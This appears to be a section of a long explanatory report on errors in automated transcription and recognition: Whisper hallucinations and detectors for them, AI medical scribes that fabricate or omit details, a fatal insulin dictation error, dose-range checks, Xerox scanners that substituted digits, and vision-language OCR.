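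Lowering the no-speech limit helps some versions of Whisper more than others. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered it from 0.6 to 0.5 for large-v3, the average share of non-speech clips with text fell only from about 47% to 46%. For the medium-sized version, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the share from 29.5% to 13.1%, but Whisper also rejected 0.8% of real speech clips as silence, up from 0.14%. A missing sentence can be as serious as an invented one, though the extra rejections may be acceptable if the program marks each gap for someone to check.

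### Newer recognisers invent text too

OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper is now a legacy product, and newer transcription models are available, according to Real Python. Other companies' recognisers have also overtaken Whisper in accuracy. Zolkepli gives an average word error rate across 25 European languages of 8.1% for Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 and 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. People still use Whisper partly because it covers 99 languages.

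Hallucination is not specific to OpenAI's models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of company earnings calls, and paid annotators to listen and mark every word with no basis in the audio. All seven models hallucinated, with a rate of 23.8% for Whisper large-v3 and 33.7% for Nvidia's Parakeet.

These rates are far above what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose the 3,611 clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. But the clips came from a set of 57,390, so large-v3 hallucinated in at least 1.5% of the whole set, and Parakeet in at least 2.1%. The annotators also counted single words such as "you" and "okay", whereas Koenecke and colleagues looked for longer additions, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2023.

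Some recent recognisers attach a large general-purpose language model to the part that processes sound, which might strengthen the prior. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech and not of OpenAI's Whisper, tested several of these recognisers on noise files with no speech. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. A version that the researchers trained to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5%.

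Such models can also take written instructions, and these can cause errors. A user might supply a list of names so that the recogniser spells them correctly. In *Preference-ASR* (2026), Qwen3-Omni inserted names from its instructions that nobody had said, and its word error rate on names rose from 5.12% to 12.85%. A plausibility check against the same list would accept all the inserted names.

Developers can train a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking, but it may then miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on a lot of non-speech audio. It wrote words on 16.7% of silent clips, against 61.9% for large-v3, but recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, against 69.8%. He then trained large-v3 on both non-speech audio and spoken phrases, to teach it to write "thank you for watching" only when a voice said it. The best resulting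 model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%. Zolkepli ran these tests without Whisper's usual retries, so the starting rates are higher than some users would see.

### How well confidence scores flag inventions

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested whether Whisper's three scores can identify hallucinations in the earnings calls. They trained a simple classifier on the scores and measured its F1, which combines the share of hallucinations it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. The classifier scored 23.6% out of a possible 100%, no better than flagging every transcript would have. The scores fell for poor sound in general, so they could not distinguish an invented phrase from a real one that was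 badly recorded.

Without a correct transcript to compare with, a list of known phrases did little better than guessing. It scored 53.8% on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The best single sign under the same condition was unusually fast text, measured in characters per second, which scored 68.2%. Zolkepli's results help explain why the list failed. On recordings without voices, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on his much longer list, but so did roughly a fifth of its outputs on recordings of speech. A match is therefore good evidence of a hallucination only if something else has already shown that nobody was talking.

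The numbers inside the model contain more useful information. Jasiński and colleagues trained a second network on those that pass through Whisper's decoder as it writes. This detector found about two thirds of the hallucinations, and roughly six in ten of its warnings were right. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar signals in the encoder. Adjusting these signals during transcription reduced the share of non-speech clips for which large-v3 wrote text from 86.88% to 27.33%. Both methods need access to the model's internal numbers, so a customer who receives only a transcript from an online service can't use them.

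Even the better detector would leave about a third of the hallucinations unmarked, so a reviewer who played only the marked passages would miss them. Jasiński and colleagues compared it with two other detectors that had the correct transcript, and 12% of the hallucinations were missed by all three. Almost all of these were single short words such as "was" or "the".

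## Wrong doses, drugs and events in records made from speech

Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, died in Alabama in March 2008 after staff at a rehabilitation facility gave her 80 units of insulin instead of the 8 her doctor had dictated. Human typists made the mistake, but the typed dose then went through the same people as a speech recogniser's output would. The error reached her because nobody compared the typed dose with what the doctor had said.

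### An unsigned summary that became an order

Juno had gone to Thomas Hospital in Fairhope for treatment of a clogged dialysis port. She developed complications after she went home, and her doctor decided to send her to the rehabilitation facility, according to *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, a legal review of the case by Rubin, Russell and Cohn. He dictated a discharge summary and medication orders. The hospital's American contractor passed the dictation to two firms in India, whose employees typed and returned a summary listing 80 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The error may have arisen because "eight units" sounds like "eighty units".

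The hospital's check for such errors was that the doctor had to review the summary and sign it, but a nurse needed the medication details before he had done so. Two other forms listed them, but the records department was scanning both, so the nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an admission order that carried the doctor's signature. Staff at the facility had good reason to think he had approved 80 units, although he had never seen the number. They gave Juno the insulin on 19 March, and she died eight days later without regaining consciousness.

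Calling the doctor to read back the dose would almost certainly have caught the error. Rubin and colleagues add that a quick look in a drug reference might have shown the dose was fairly large, but neither the nurse nor anyone at the facility questioned it.

In December 2012 a jury awarded Juno's family $140 million against the hospital and the transcription companies. All the defendants had denied liability, but one of the Indian firms settled shortly before the verdict. The Associated Press's *Ala. hospital must pay $140M in ex-patient's death* (2012) reports that the hospital called the award excessive and planned to appeal.

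Some of the most damaging details come only from the family's lawyers, in their press release *Jury Holds Hospital & Transcription Company Responsible for Fatal Medication Error* (PR Newswire, 2012). They say that the summary contained three critical errors, that the American contractor brought in overseas reviewers to replace employees who had criticised the Indian firms' accuracy, and that the hospital kept the contractor for two years after Juno's death. They also say that the hospital saved 2 cents a line by sending the work abroad, and Rubin and colleagues' account of the trial gives the same figure.

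### What a dose-range check can catch

A dose-range check tests whether a prescribed dose is plausible. The software needs the drug, amount, unit, route and frequency in separate fields. It looks up the usual limits for that drug, sometimes adjusted for the patient's age, weight or kidney function, and compares them with the single dose and the daily total. If either is outside the limits, the software blocks the order or shows a warning that the prescriber can dismiss.

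A tenfold overdose passes a maximum-dose check whenever the intended dose is no more than a tenth of the maximum. That is rare for a drug that most adults take in similar amounts, but insulin needs vary widely, and some patients take 80 units. The limits in this table are invented for illustration.

| Intended dose | Recorded dose | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol for an adult, 500 mg | 5,000 mg | 1,000 mg | Stops the error |
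| Morphine for a 5 kg infant, 0.5 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg for any patient | Misses the error |
| Morphine for a 5 kg infant, 0.5 mg | 5 mg | 0.2 mg per kg, so 1 mg | Stops the error |
| Insulin, 8 units | 80 units | 100 units for any patient | Misses the error |
| Insulin, 8 units | 80 units | Twice the patient's last dose, so 16 units | Stops the error |
| Insulin, 80 units | 8 units | Twice the patient's last dose, so 160 units | Misses the error |

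Comparing a dose with the patient's last one works like the utility's comparison with a customer's own past usage. But it requires a past dose, and Juno was new to the facility. The dose must also be in a database field, so a number that a nurse copies onto a paper order can't be checked this way until someone types it into a computer.

A dose check can also catch a wrong drug by luck. In an example from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a speech recogniser transcribed 4 mg of Rapamune, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, as 4 mg of verapamil, a heart drug. Doctors usually prescribe at least 40 mg of verapamil at a time, so a check for a minimum dose would flag the order. If the two drugs had similar doses, a dose check would miss the error, and someone would have to compare the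 order with the patient's medication list or diagnosis.

A correct warning works only if the prescriber takes it seriously. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged roughly half of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

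Both studies cover warnings about allergies, duplicate drugs and interactions as well as doses, so the figure for tenfold overdoses could be quite different. But the habit of dismissing warnings probably carries over, and a doctor who has already dismissed twenty harmless ones that day may dismiss an overdose warning without reading it. Hospitals can reduce the risk by showing fewer warnings and by blocking extreme doses until a second person approves them.

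### Twenty approved note-taking systems in Ontario

Many doctors now use an AI scribe instead of dictating notes. The scribe records the whole consultation, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and a language model writes a structured note for the doctor to approve. The language model can introduce new errors even when the transcript is perfect, because writing the note requires judging what matters, who said it and whether it happened.

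The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province approved 20 suppliers of systems that write medical notes from recorded consultations. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders returned the notes their systems produced, and medical professionals assessed them.

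Nine of the 20 systems fabricated content. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

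Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each system errs in ordinary use. The results may also overstate the systems' accuracy, because suppliers ran them on their own premises with no evaluator watching. The suppliers signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

Accuracy had little effect on which suppliers Supply Ontario approved. It counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A supplier needed 371 points overall but had no minimum score for accuracy, so it could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

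Guidelines called for doctors to review the notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended a sign-off control that requires this confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with suppliers to see whether future contracts could include one. It also agreed to set minimum scores in future technical evaluations, but refused to give accuracy more weight.

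If the software also holds back a note until someone signs it, a tick-box control would prevent what happened to Juno, whose dose reached an order before her doctor had reviewed it. But it can't show that the doctor compared the note with the conversation, because a doctor can tick a box as quickly as dismiss an alert.

The consultations the auditor checked were simulated, so no patients were harmed, and she warned only of what such errors could lead to. A lack of reported harm from scribes in real use is weak evidence that they are safe, at least in England. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), notes signs that the systems for reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature enough for anyone to be confident that new risks are being identified. HSSIB is investigating scribes and expects to publish its report in summer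 2027.

### One note in three

A larger test, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how often scribes err. It ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of real doctors with actors playing patients, and the researchers wrote others. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important one, and a third settled disagreements. After this review, 31.3% of the notes still counted as having at least one error.

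Doctors checked samples of the surviving errors. A physician on the research team accepted 20 of 21, and an outside clinician accepted 12 of 12. Both also accepted all the errors they saw that the models had rejected, 13 in total. This suggests that the models were strict, or that doctors tend to agree when shown a possible error.

The error rate depends heavily on the standard used to count errors. When the researchers gave one model more lenient instructions, it confirmed 79.0% of the possible errors in a sample instead of 9.3%. The share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% across the standards they tried, so a supplier's error rate is hard to interpret without the rules for counting. The scribes also had no patient records in the test, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

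Different checks could catch different errors. One scribe recorded a temperature of 13.7°C, which is absurd for a patient well enough to talk to a doctor. A simple limit would reject it. When a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, another scribe wrote "500mg up to four times daily". That is half the prescribed dose, and an upper limit would not catch it because many people take that amount. A third note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, for a patient who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. Comparing the note with her existing prescriptions might reveal the error.

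Two scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. Software could flag these errors without medical knowledge by checking whether a note marked as a phone call contains examination findings. Missed spoken corrections are harder to detect. In one consultation, a doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded that the splint had been fitted. Two of the freight negotiators similarly missed the haulier's correction.

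In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a falsely recorded allergy could delay treatment. The note should have had a blank field and a question for the doctor. Fox and colleagues found that the scribes also invented names instead of marking the gaps. One patient's inaudible name became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

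### A missing "null" and an officer who became a frog

Patients in England have found similar errors in their own records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, reports on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from the public. Several people said they had noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One of them, also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and later heard it described as a typo.

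In the best-known case, which reached the press at the end of August, an AI scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no sign of damage to the insulation around the nerves. The patient was wrongly informed of a condition that underlies multiple sclerosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this case from the Guardian, along with three others. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac from a doctor who had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

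The letter reads plausibly without the word "null", because demyelination is an ordinary finding in a neurology letter. A confidence score may not reveal the error, because a missing word, like the meter's missing decimal point, has no score. The original test result still existed, so anyone who compared the letter with it would have seen the difference. The only source for the Prozac advice was the conversation, so a reviewer would need the recording or the doctor's or patient's memory of it.

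Patients are well placed to catch such errors because they were in the room. But nearly 90% of the poll's respondents who had an appointment in the past year said they weren't aware of a scribe being used. Their doctors may not have used one, but any patients whose doctors did had no particular reason to check their records for its mistakes. Healthwatch England cautions that it's unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

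In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, tested two products, Draft One and Code Four, that draft police reports from body-camera recordings. According to one draft, an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant told the local television station Fox 13 that the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. News reports disagree on which product wrote the sentence.

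The recording did contain the film, so this was not a hallucination like the sentences that Whisper adds to silence. The software failed to separate the film from the real events, as the McDonald's system failed to separate two lanes of cars. The police noticed the frog, as anyone who read the draft would. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have said that a suspect threatened someone, and an officer reviewing it at the end of a long shift might have missed the error.

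### English rules on scribes as medical devices

Published accounts disagree on whether English rules treat scribes as medical devices. The Auditor General of Ontario wrote that NHS England had told hospitals and doctors in April 2025 to use only systems registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, but this account is out of date. Stanciuc wrote in August 2026 that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had not classified scribes as medical devices, which is too broad a claim.

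NHS England's earlier guidance caused confusion by in effect treating every AI scribe as a medical device, according to the law firm Bristows in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. NHS England removed that part of its guidance when the regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026.

Under this guidance, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. Software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, or drafts a letter, for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Software that suggests diagnoses is one, and so is software that orders tests without a clinician's approval. Advertising also counts, so a scribe that only writes summaries becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis. The Royal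 College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them.

The change may matter less for accuracy than it seems, because Class I status alone never required an outside body to test a scribe. Certification by such a body begins at Class IIa. But the new rules depend on human review, because they exempt products whose output a clinician checks. NHS England's letter to hospitals, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also asks organisations to audit their notes regularly.

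Some doctors object that this arrangement relies on them to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. The rules may change again, because a national commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026 and the government is due to respond.

### How many errors clinicians catch before they sign

Zhou and colleagues measured how well review removes errors, using 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. A speech recogniser produced the first draft, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the note. The researchers played each recording repeatedly to make their own transcript, then compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and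 so affect the patient's care, including through billing or legal disputes.

| Version | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The 2026 review *For the record* cites the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review of draft notes makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from transcriptionists, who reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. Doctors then roughly halved the number that remained. A doctor who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the effect of sign-off alone may be closer to that halving.

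Neither figure applies directly today. The transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors, so doctors might catch a larger share of the errors in a raw draft. But many of the recogniser's mistakes in 2016 were nonsense that any reader would notice. It turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", and "lamotrigine therapy" into "layman will try therapy". The language models in today's scribes write fluent sentences, so their errors are harder to spot.

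A dangerous error can be as small as two missing words. In one case, a doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The recogniser dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note therefore called for six doses a day whether or not the patient was in pain. A dose-range check would be unlikely to flag this, because the drug, dose and frequency are all ordinary.

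Timing may also limit which errors doctors catch. Half of them signed more than 23 hours after the corrected note came back, and one took 146 days. By then a doctor may not remember whether he said "as needed", and has to judge whether the note sounds right. Doctors signed other notes within a minute of getting them back, which left little time to read them.

The newer studies mostly count errors in drafts and don't follow the same notes through to signature. Fox and colleagues say they didn't measure which errors clinicians catch when signing, but they cite a preprint from a scribe supplier that compared clinicians with an automated reviewer. In 385 consultations, the automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed errors in about three quarters of the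 faulty notes. However, the reviewer may have been too strict, and the clinicians may have read more carefully in a study than they would at the end of a clinic.

Fox and colleagues also cite *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), a study from the London company Tortus AI. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if hallucinations occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the first ten sentences still has good reason to read the other twenty.

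*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 were using an AI scribe. Of those 141, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Still, 55% rated the notes better than their usual ones. The survey can count only the errors that doctors noticed, so a low figure could mean that the scribe made few errors or that doctors missed them.

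Few studies compare AI-written notes with human ones, and suppliers conducted some of them. One supplier's study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same consultations. Either doctors add a surprising amount of unsupported information to their notes, or the study defined hallucination broadly. Either way, the fair comparison for an AI scribe is an ordinary doctor's note, which also contains errors.

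Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch because, as *For the record* points out, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing from text that may otherwise be entirely correct. In Ontario, missing mental-health details were the most common failure. To find such a gap, the doctor has to remember the consultation or check the transcript.

Clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, according to *For the record*. At that rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would spend two and a quarter hours editing. Yet 80% of the scribe users in the British survey said they now spend less time on documentation. Some of that saving comes from not typing, but some may come from reading the drafts too quickly.

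## Scanners that replaced digits

A reviewer can check a meter reading against a photograph, or a doctor's note against a recording, as long as the photograph or recording is accurate. In 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, discovered that some Xerox office machines changed digits in their scans of paper documents. The errors were there before any software tried to read the text. In *A New Source of Data Errors*, the mathematician Nick Higham (2014) added scanning and photocopying to his list of reasons why a calculation's input data may be wrong.

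### Room areas and a cost table

Kriesel found the problem on 24 July 2013, in a construction plan that a company had scanned and printed again. The plan gave each room's area in a small box. On the printout, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that he had deliberately switched off character recognition, so the machine should only have taken a picture.

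In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Ted Chiang (2023) says that the areas of three rooms, originally given as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, all came out as 14.13. One machine, a WorkCentre 7535, made the same errors every time, but another, a WorkCentre 7556, produced different wrong numbers in each of three runs.

The second example was a table of costs in which a 65 had become an 85. The error stood out because the numbers in such tables usually run in ascending order, but it wasn't noticed until several weeks after the scan. When Kriesel published pictures of the table before and after scanning to demonstrate the problem, readers wrote to tell him he had missed another error, a 60 that had become an 80.

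Kriesel then printed pages of numbers in 7-point type and scanned them on the 7535. Many 6s turned into 8s, while the 6s around them stayed correct. The false 8s had the dent on the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks, so the machine had pasted in complete 8s rather than smudged the 6s.

### How a 6 becomes an 8

The machines saved their scans in JBIG2, a format that makes files of black-and-white pages very small. PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?* describes the method. The software cuts the page into small images called symbols, most of them single characters, and compares each one with the symbols it has already stored. If it finds one that is similar enough, it saves only a reference to that symbol and the new one's position on the page. Otherwise it stores the new symbol. When someone opens the file, the computer displays the stored symbol at every position saved for it. A page may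 contain hundreds of e's, so storing one image for all of them saves a lot of space.

Errors occur when the software accepts too large a difference as "similar". Suppose a page contains an 8, a clean 6 and a 6 with a speck of dirt, in that order, each on a grid of 35 pixels.

```
  8        clean 6    dirty 6
.###.      .###.      .###.
#...#      #....      #...#
#...#      #....      #....
.###.      ####.      ####.
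#...#      #...#      #...#
#...#      #...#      #...#
.###.      .###.      .###.
```

The clean 6 differs from the 8 in three pixels, and the dirty 6 in only two. If the software uses the first stored image that is close enough, the result depends on how many differing pixels it allows.

| Pixels that may differ | Images stored | Numbers in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An 8 and a 6 | 8, 6, 6 |
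| 2 | An 8 and a 6 | 8, 6, 8 |
| 3 | An 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

With a limit of two, a false 8 appears beside a correct 6, as on Kriesel's test pages. A limit of zero would be safe, but the software would store nearly every character separately, because two scanned 6s are rarely identical. Small type increases the risk because at 200 dots per inch, a 7-point digit is only about 14 pixels tall, and few pixels separate a 6 from an 8.

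A symbol can also contain more than one character. In one of Kriesel's later tests, groups of digits were identical pixel for pixel, which would be very unlikely if the machine had scanned each group separately. This may be how the label 14.13 ended up in three rooms, although 21.11 doesn't look much like 14.13. Xerox blamed a software bug in its blog posts but didn't describe it.

The false digits look sharp because each is a real piece of the scan, pasted in the wrong place. In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel describes a reader who changed the quality setting on his machine. The new scans had far fewer false digits, but the text was harder to read and some characters were illegible. An illegible character is safer than a sharp false one because, much like a rejection, it shows the user that something is wrong, and the user scans the page again.

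JBIG2 also has a method that shares images without losing information. The software still stores one image for similar symbols, but also records which pixels differ. In the example, it would save the clean 6 as the 8 with three corrections. Kriesel suspected that Xerox had left out this step, though he could not see the company's code.

### The dispute over settings

Kriesel told Xerox about the problem on 25 July. Neither the phone support staff nor the visiting technicians had heard of it, though some of them reproduced it on their own machines. After a week without a solution he published his findings, and a reader then found a notice in his machine's settings. Xerox offered three quality levels, "normal", "higher" and "highest". The notice next to "normal", which made the smallest files, read "character substitution errors may occur with some originals".

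So the company had known that this setting could change characters. In *Update on Scanning Issue*, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin replied to a customer and defended the setting as useful for storing large numbers of low-quality images or sending them over slow connections. He expected most customers to use better settings for important numbers. But someone who picks a setting called "normal" has little reason to expect false digits. The notice appeared only in the administrator's web page and the manuals, so a person who received the file by email would not see it.

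Xerox at first attributed the problem to settings. Its engineer Francis Tse wrote that the company did "not normally see" substitutions at the factory defaults. On 7 August Dastin assured customers that no characters would change at those settings. The next day a customer reported false characters on two models even at the highest quality. Xerox looked at his images and replied that it was confident they showed something else.

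On 9 August Kriesel tested a WorkCentre 7545 at "higher", the factory default, and 300 dots per inch, above the 200 that Xerox had defined as sufficient. Digits still changed. *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, by Kriesel, reports that he sent Tse his settings and test page before publishing, and that Xerox got the same result on its own machines. Two days later he tried the last setting, "highest". *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, also by Kriesel, gives the sizes of the three files as 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, and even the largest contained false digits.

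That evening Dastin acknowledged a software bug. He wrote that the better settings made substitutions much less likely but did not rule them out. Two days later, Xerox (2013) said in a Q&A that substitution at the default settings was "unlikely" for normal office documents. It blamed "stress documents", meaning pages that combine features such as small type, stray pixels and repeated scanning.

Kriesel objected that the replaced 6s had been perfectly readable on paper. He and Xerox may both be right. His test page fits Xerox's description because it had small type and he had printed it from an earlier scan. But construction plans often have small type, and offices regularly scan printouts of earlier scans. His tests show that a readable page could come out wrong at the recommended settings, but they can't show how often this happened to ordinary letters and invoices.

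Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) dates the first patches to 22 August and the last to 10 October. Kriesel had tested a patch beforehand and found no more substitutions. One customer complained that some numbers still changed after he installed his patch. A Xerox manager visited him and reported that they had found no substitutions and had agreed that the machine was working properly.

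The fix could not repair old files. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and hundreds of thousands of affected machines were in use. Xerox sold many of them through dealers and had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many owners had installed the fix. Kriesel also received an email about a similar error on a Brother machine, but Brother denied the error and he couldn't confirm it.

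Kriesel warned of wrong medicine doses and unsafe bridges but named no one who had been harmed. This is only weak evidence that nobody was, because companies that contacted him, some in security-critical fields, feared publicity, and a person who acts on a false digit in an old scan may never learn where it came from.

### Checks that use only the scan

A limit on room areas would not have caught the errors in the plan, because 14 square metres is an ordinary size for a room. The number was absurd only in comparison with a smaller room labelled with a larger area. Given the drawing's scale, software could make the same comparison by measuring each room.

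The order of the numbers in the cost table gave a weaker check. If 65 becomes 85 in a column that runs 60, 65, 70, the error stands out because the next number is smaller, but if the next number is 90, the column still looks correctly ordered. In an unsorted price list, the same change would probably pass any test of the number alone, though a total or check digit might expose it.

Confidence scores didn't help either. The compression software had to measure how similar two symbols were, but users never saw that measurement. If someone later ran OCR on the file, the program would find a clean, well-formed 8 and could justifiably give it a high score, because the image does show an 8.

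Comparing two scans of the same page would have revealed a problem with the 7556, which produced different numbers from run to run, but not with the 7535, which repeated the same wrong numbers. Scanning the page again as a TIFF file would have been safer, because Xerox said its TIFF scans did not use JBIG2.

Human review fails in the same way if the reviewer has only the scan. If a clerk types prices from a scanned list into a database and a colleague checks the entries against the scan, the colleague may catch every typing error but will still approve an 85 that was 65 on paper. The reviewer has to check the entries against the original source, in this case the paper that was scanned.

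A paper document may be a printout of a scan rather than the original. The company printed its construction plan from one, so a builder could have checked every number against that sheet and found nothing wrong.

An office can also test the machine by scanning a page of known numbers. Kriesel found false digits on the first page in all his tests. The test page needs small type, and someone has to compare the scan with the original numbers. A clean scan is only weak evidence that the machine copies other kinds of page correctly. If the scan does contain false digits, the office still won't know which old documents are wrong.

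After a call with Dastin and Tse, Kriesel suggested two remedies in *Conference call with Xerox*. Xerox could remove this kind of compression, or it could watermark every file that used it and make users dismiss a warning before each such scan. Later readers who saw the watermark would at least know that they needed the paper original, if it still existed.

### Destroying the paper after scanning

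Many offices scan documents so they can throw the paper away. Under German law, federal authorities may do this only if the scan matches the paper in image and content, according to guidance from the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive. For a file from one of the affected Xerox machines, nobody can confirm that match once the paper is gone. On the call, Kriesel told Tse that if he disputed a JBIG2 document, Xerox could not prove him wrong. By Kriesel's account, Tse agreed and called it a matter of probability.

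The Bundesarchiv's *Gescannte Dokumente als Beweismittel in prozessualen Verfahren* (2024) explains that German courts weigh evidence freely, so a judge can still accept a scan if other evidence supports it. Kriesel's conclusion that scans from the affected machines have no legal value therefore goes too far, at least in Germany, though he described his legal analysis as amateurish.

In March 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) prohibited federal agencies from using pattern matching and substitution in legally significant scans. The rule, quoted in Johnson (2015), *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, also bans the method that records the differing pixels. That method loses no information, so the ban is stricter than it needs to be. PDF Tools, which sells software for such files, thinks the authorities assumed that most users would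 not look into the difference between the two methods. A simple ban is easier to follow than a rule that depends on a setting, especially after a case in which the manufacturer was wrong about its own settings.

The BSI's test specification, *Ersetzendes Scannen (RESISCAN) Anlage P* (2020), also forbids an office to destroy the originals before it has finished its quality control. Staff must also check whether an incoming document is itself a copy, which could have helped with a sheet like the reprinted construction plan. For documents that need very high protection, one person must make the scan and another must check it. The BSI issued a new version in December 2024.

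For ordinary documents, the 2020 version requires at least spot checks. These can miss rare errors. If one page in a hundred has a false digit and a clerk checks 50 pages at random, the chance that the sample includes a bad page is about 39%. To find the false digit, the clerk then has to compare the scan with the paper original number by number.

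## Vision-language models that rewrite the text they read

The Xerox machines changed digits in the scanned image itself. A vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures as well as text, can receive a sharp and correct image and still return words that differ from those in it. It may correct a misspelling that the user needed to keep, or fill in illegible letters. This problem is becoming more important as companies replace older OCR programs with such models.

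### From a page image to text

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns patches of the page image into lists of numbers, and a connector converts these into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then writes the transcript one token at a time, as Whisper's decoder does, but from an image instead of sound. Even when the print is clear, the model can replace an unlikely word with a likelier one that resembles it.

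Older recognisers such as Tesseract and docTR, which researchers call traditional OCR, move along a line and estimate which character each part of the image shows. They have at most a weak language prior. The image largely fixes the length and alphabet of their output, so they rarely add a phrase. If a worn "e" looks like a "c", they write "c", and the result is often a nonsense word that a reader will notice. A vision-language model is more likely to write a real word, which is usually right, but its errors are harder to spot.

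### Misspelt words on 1,455 pages

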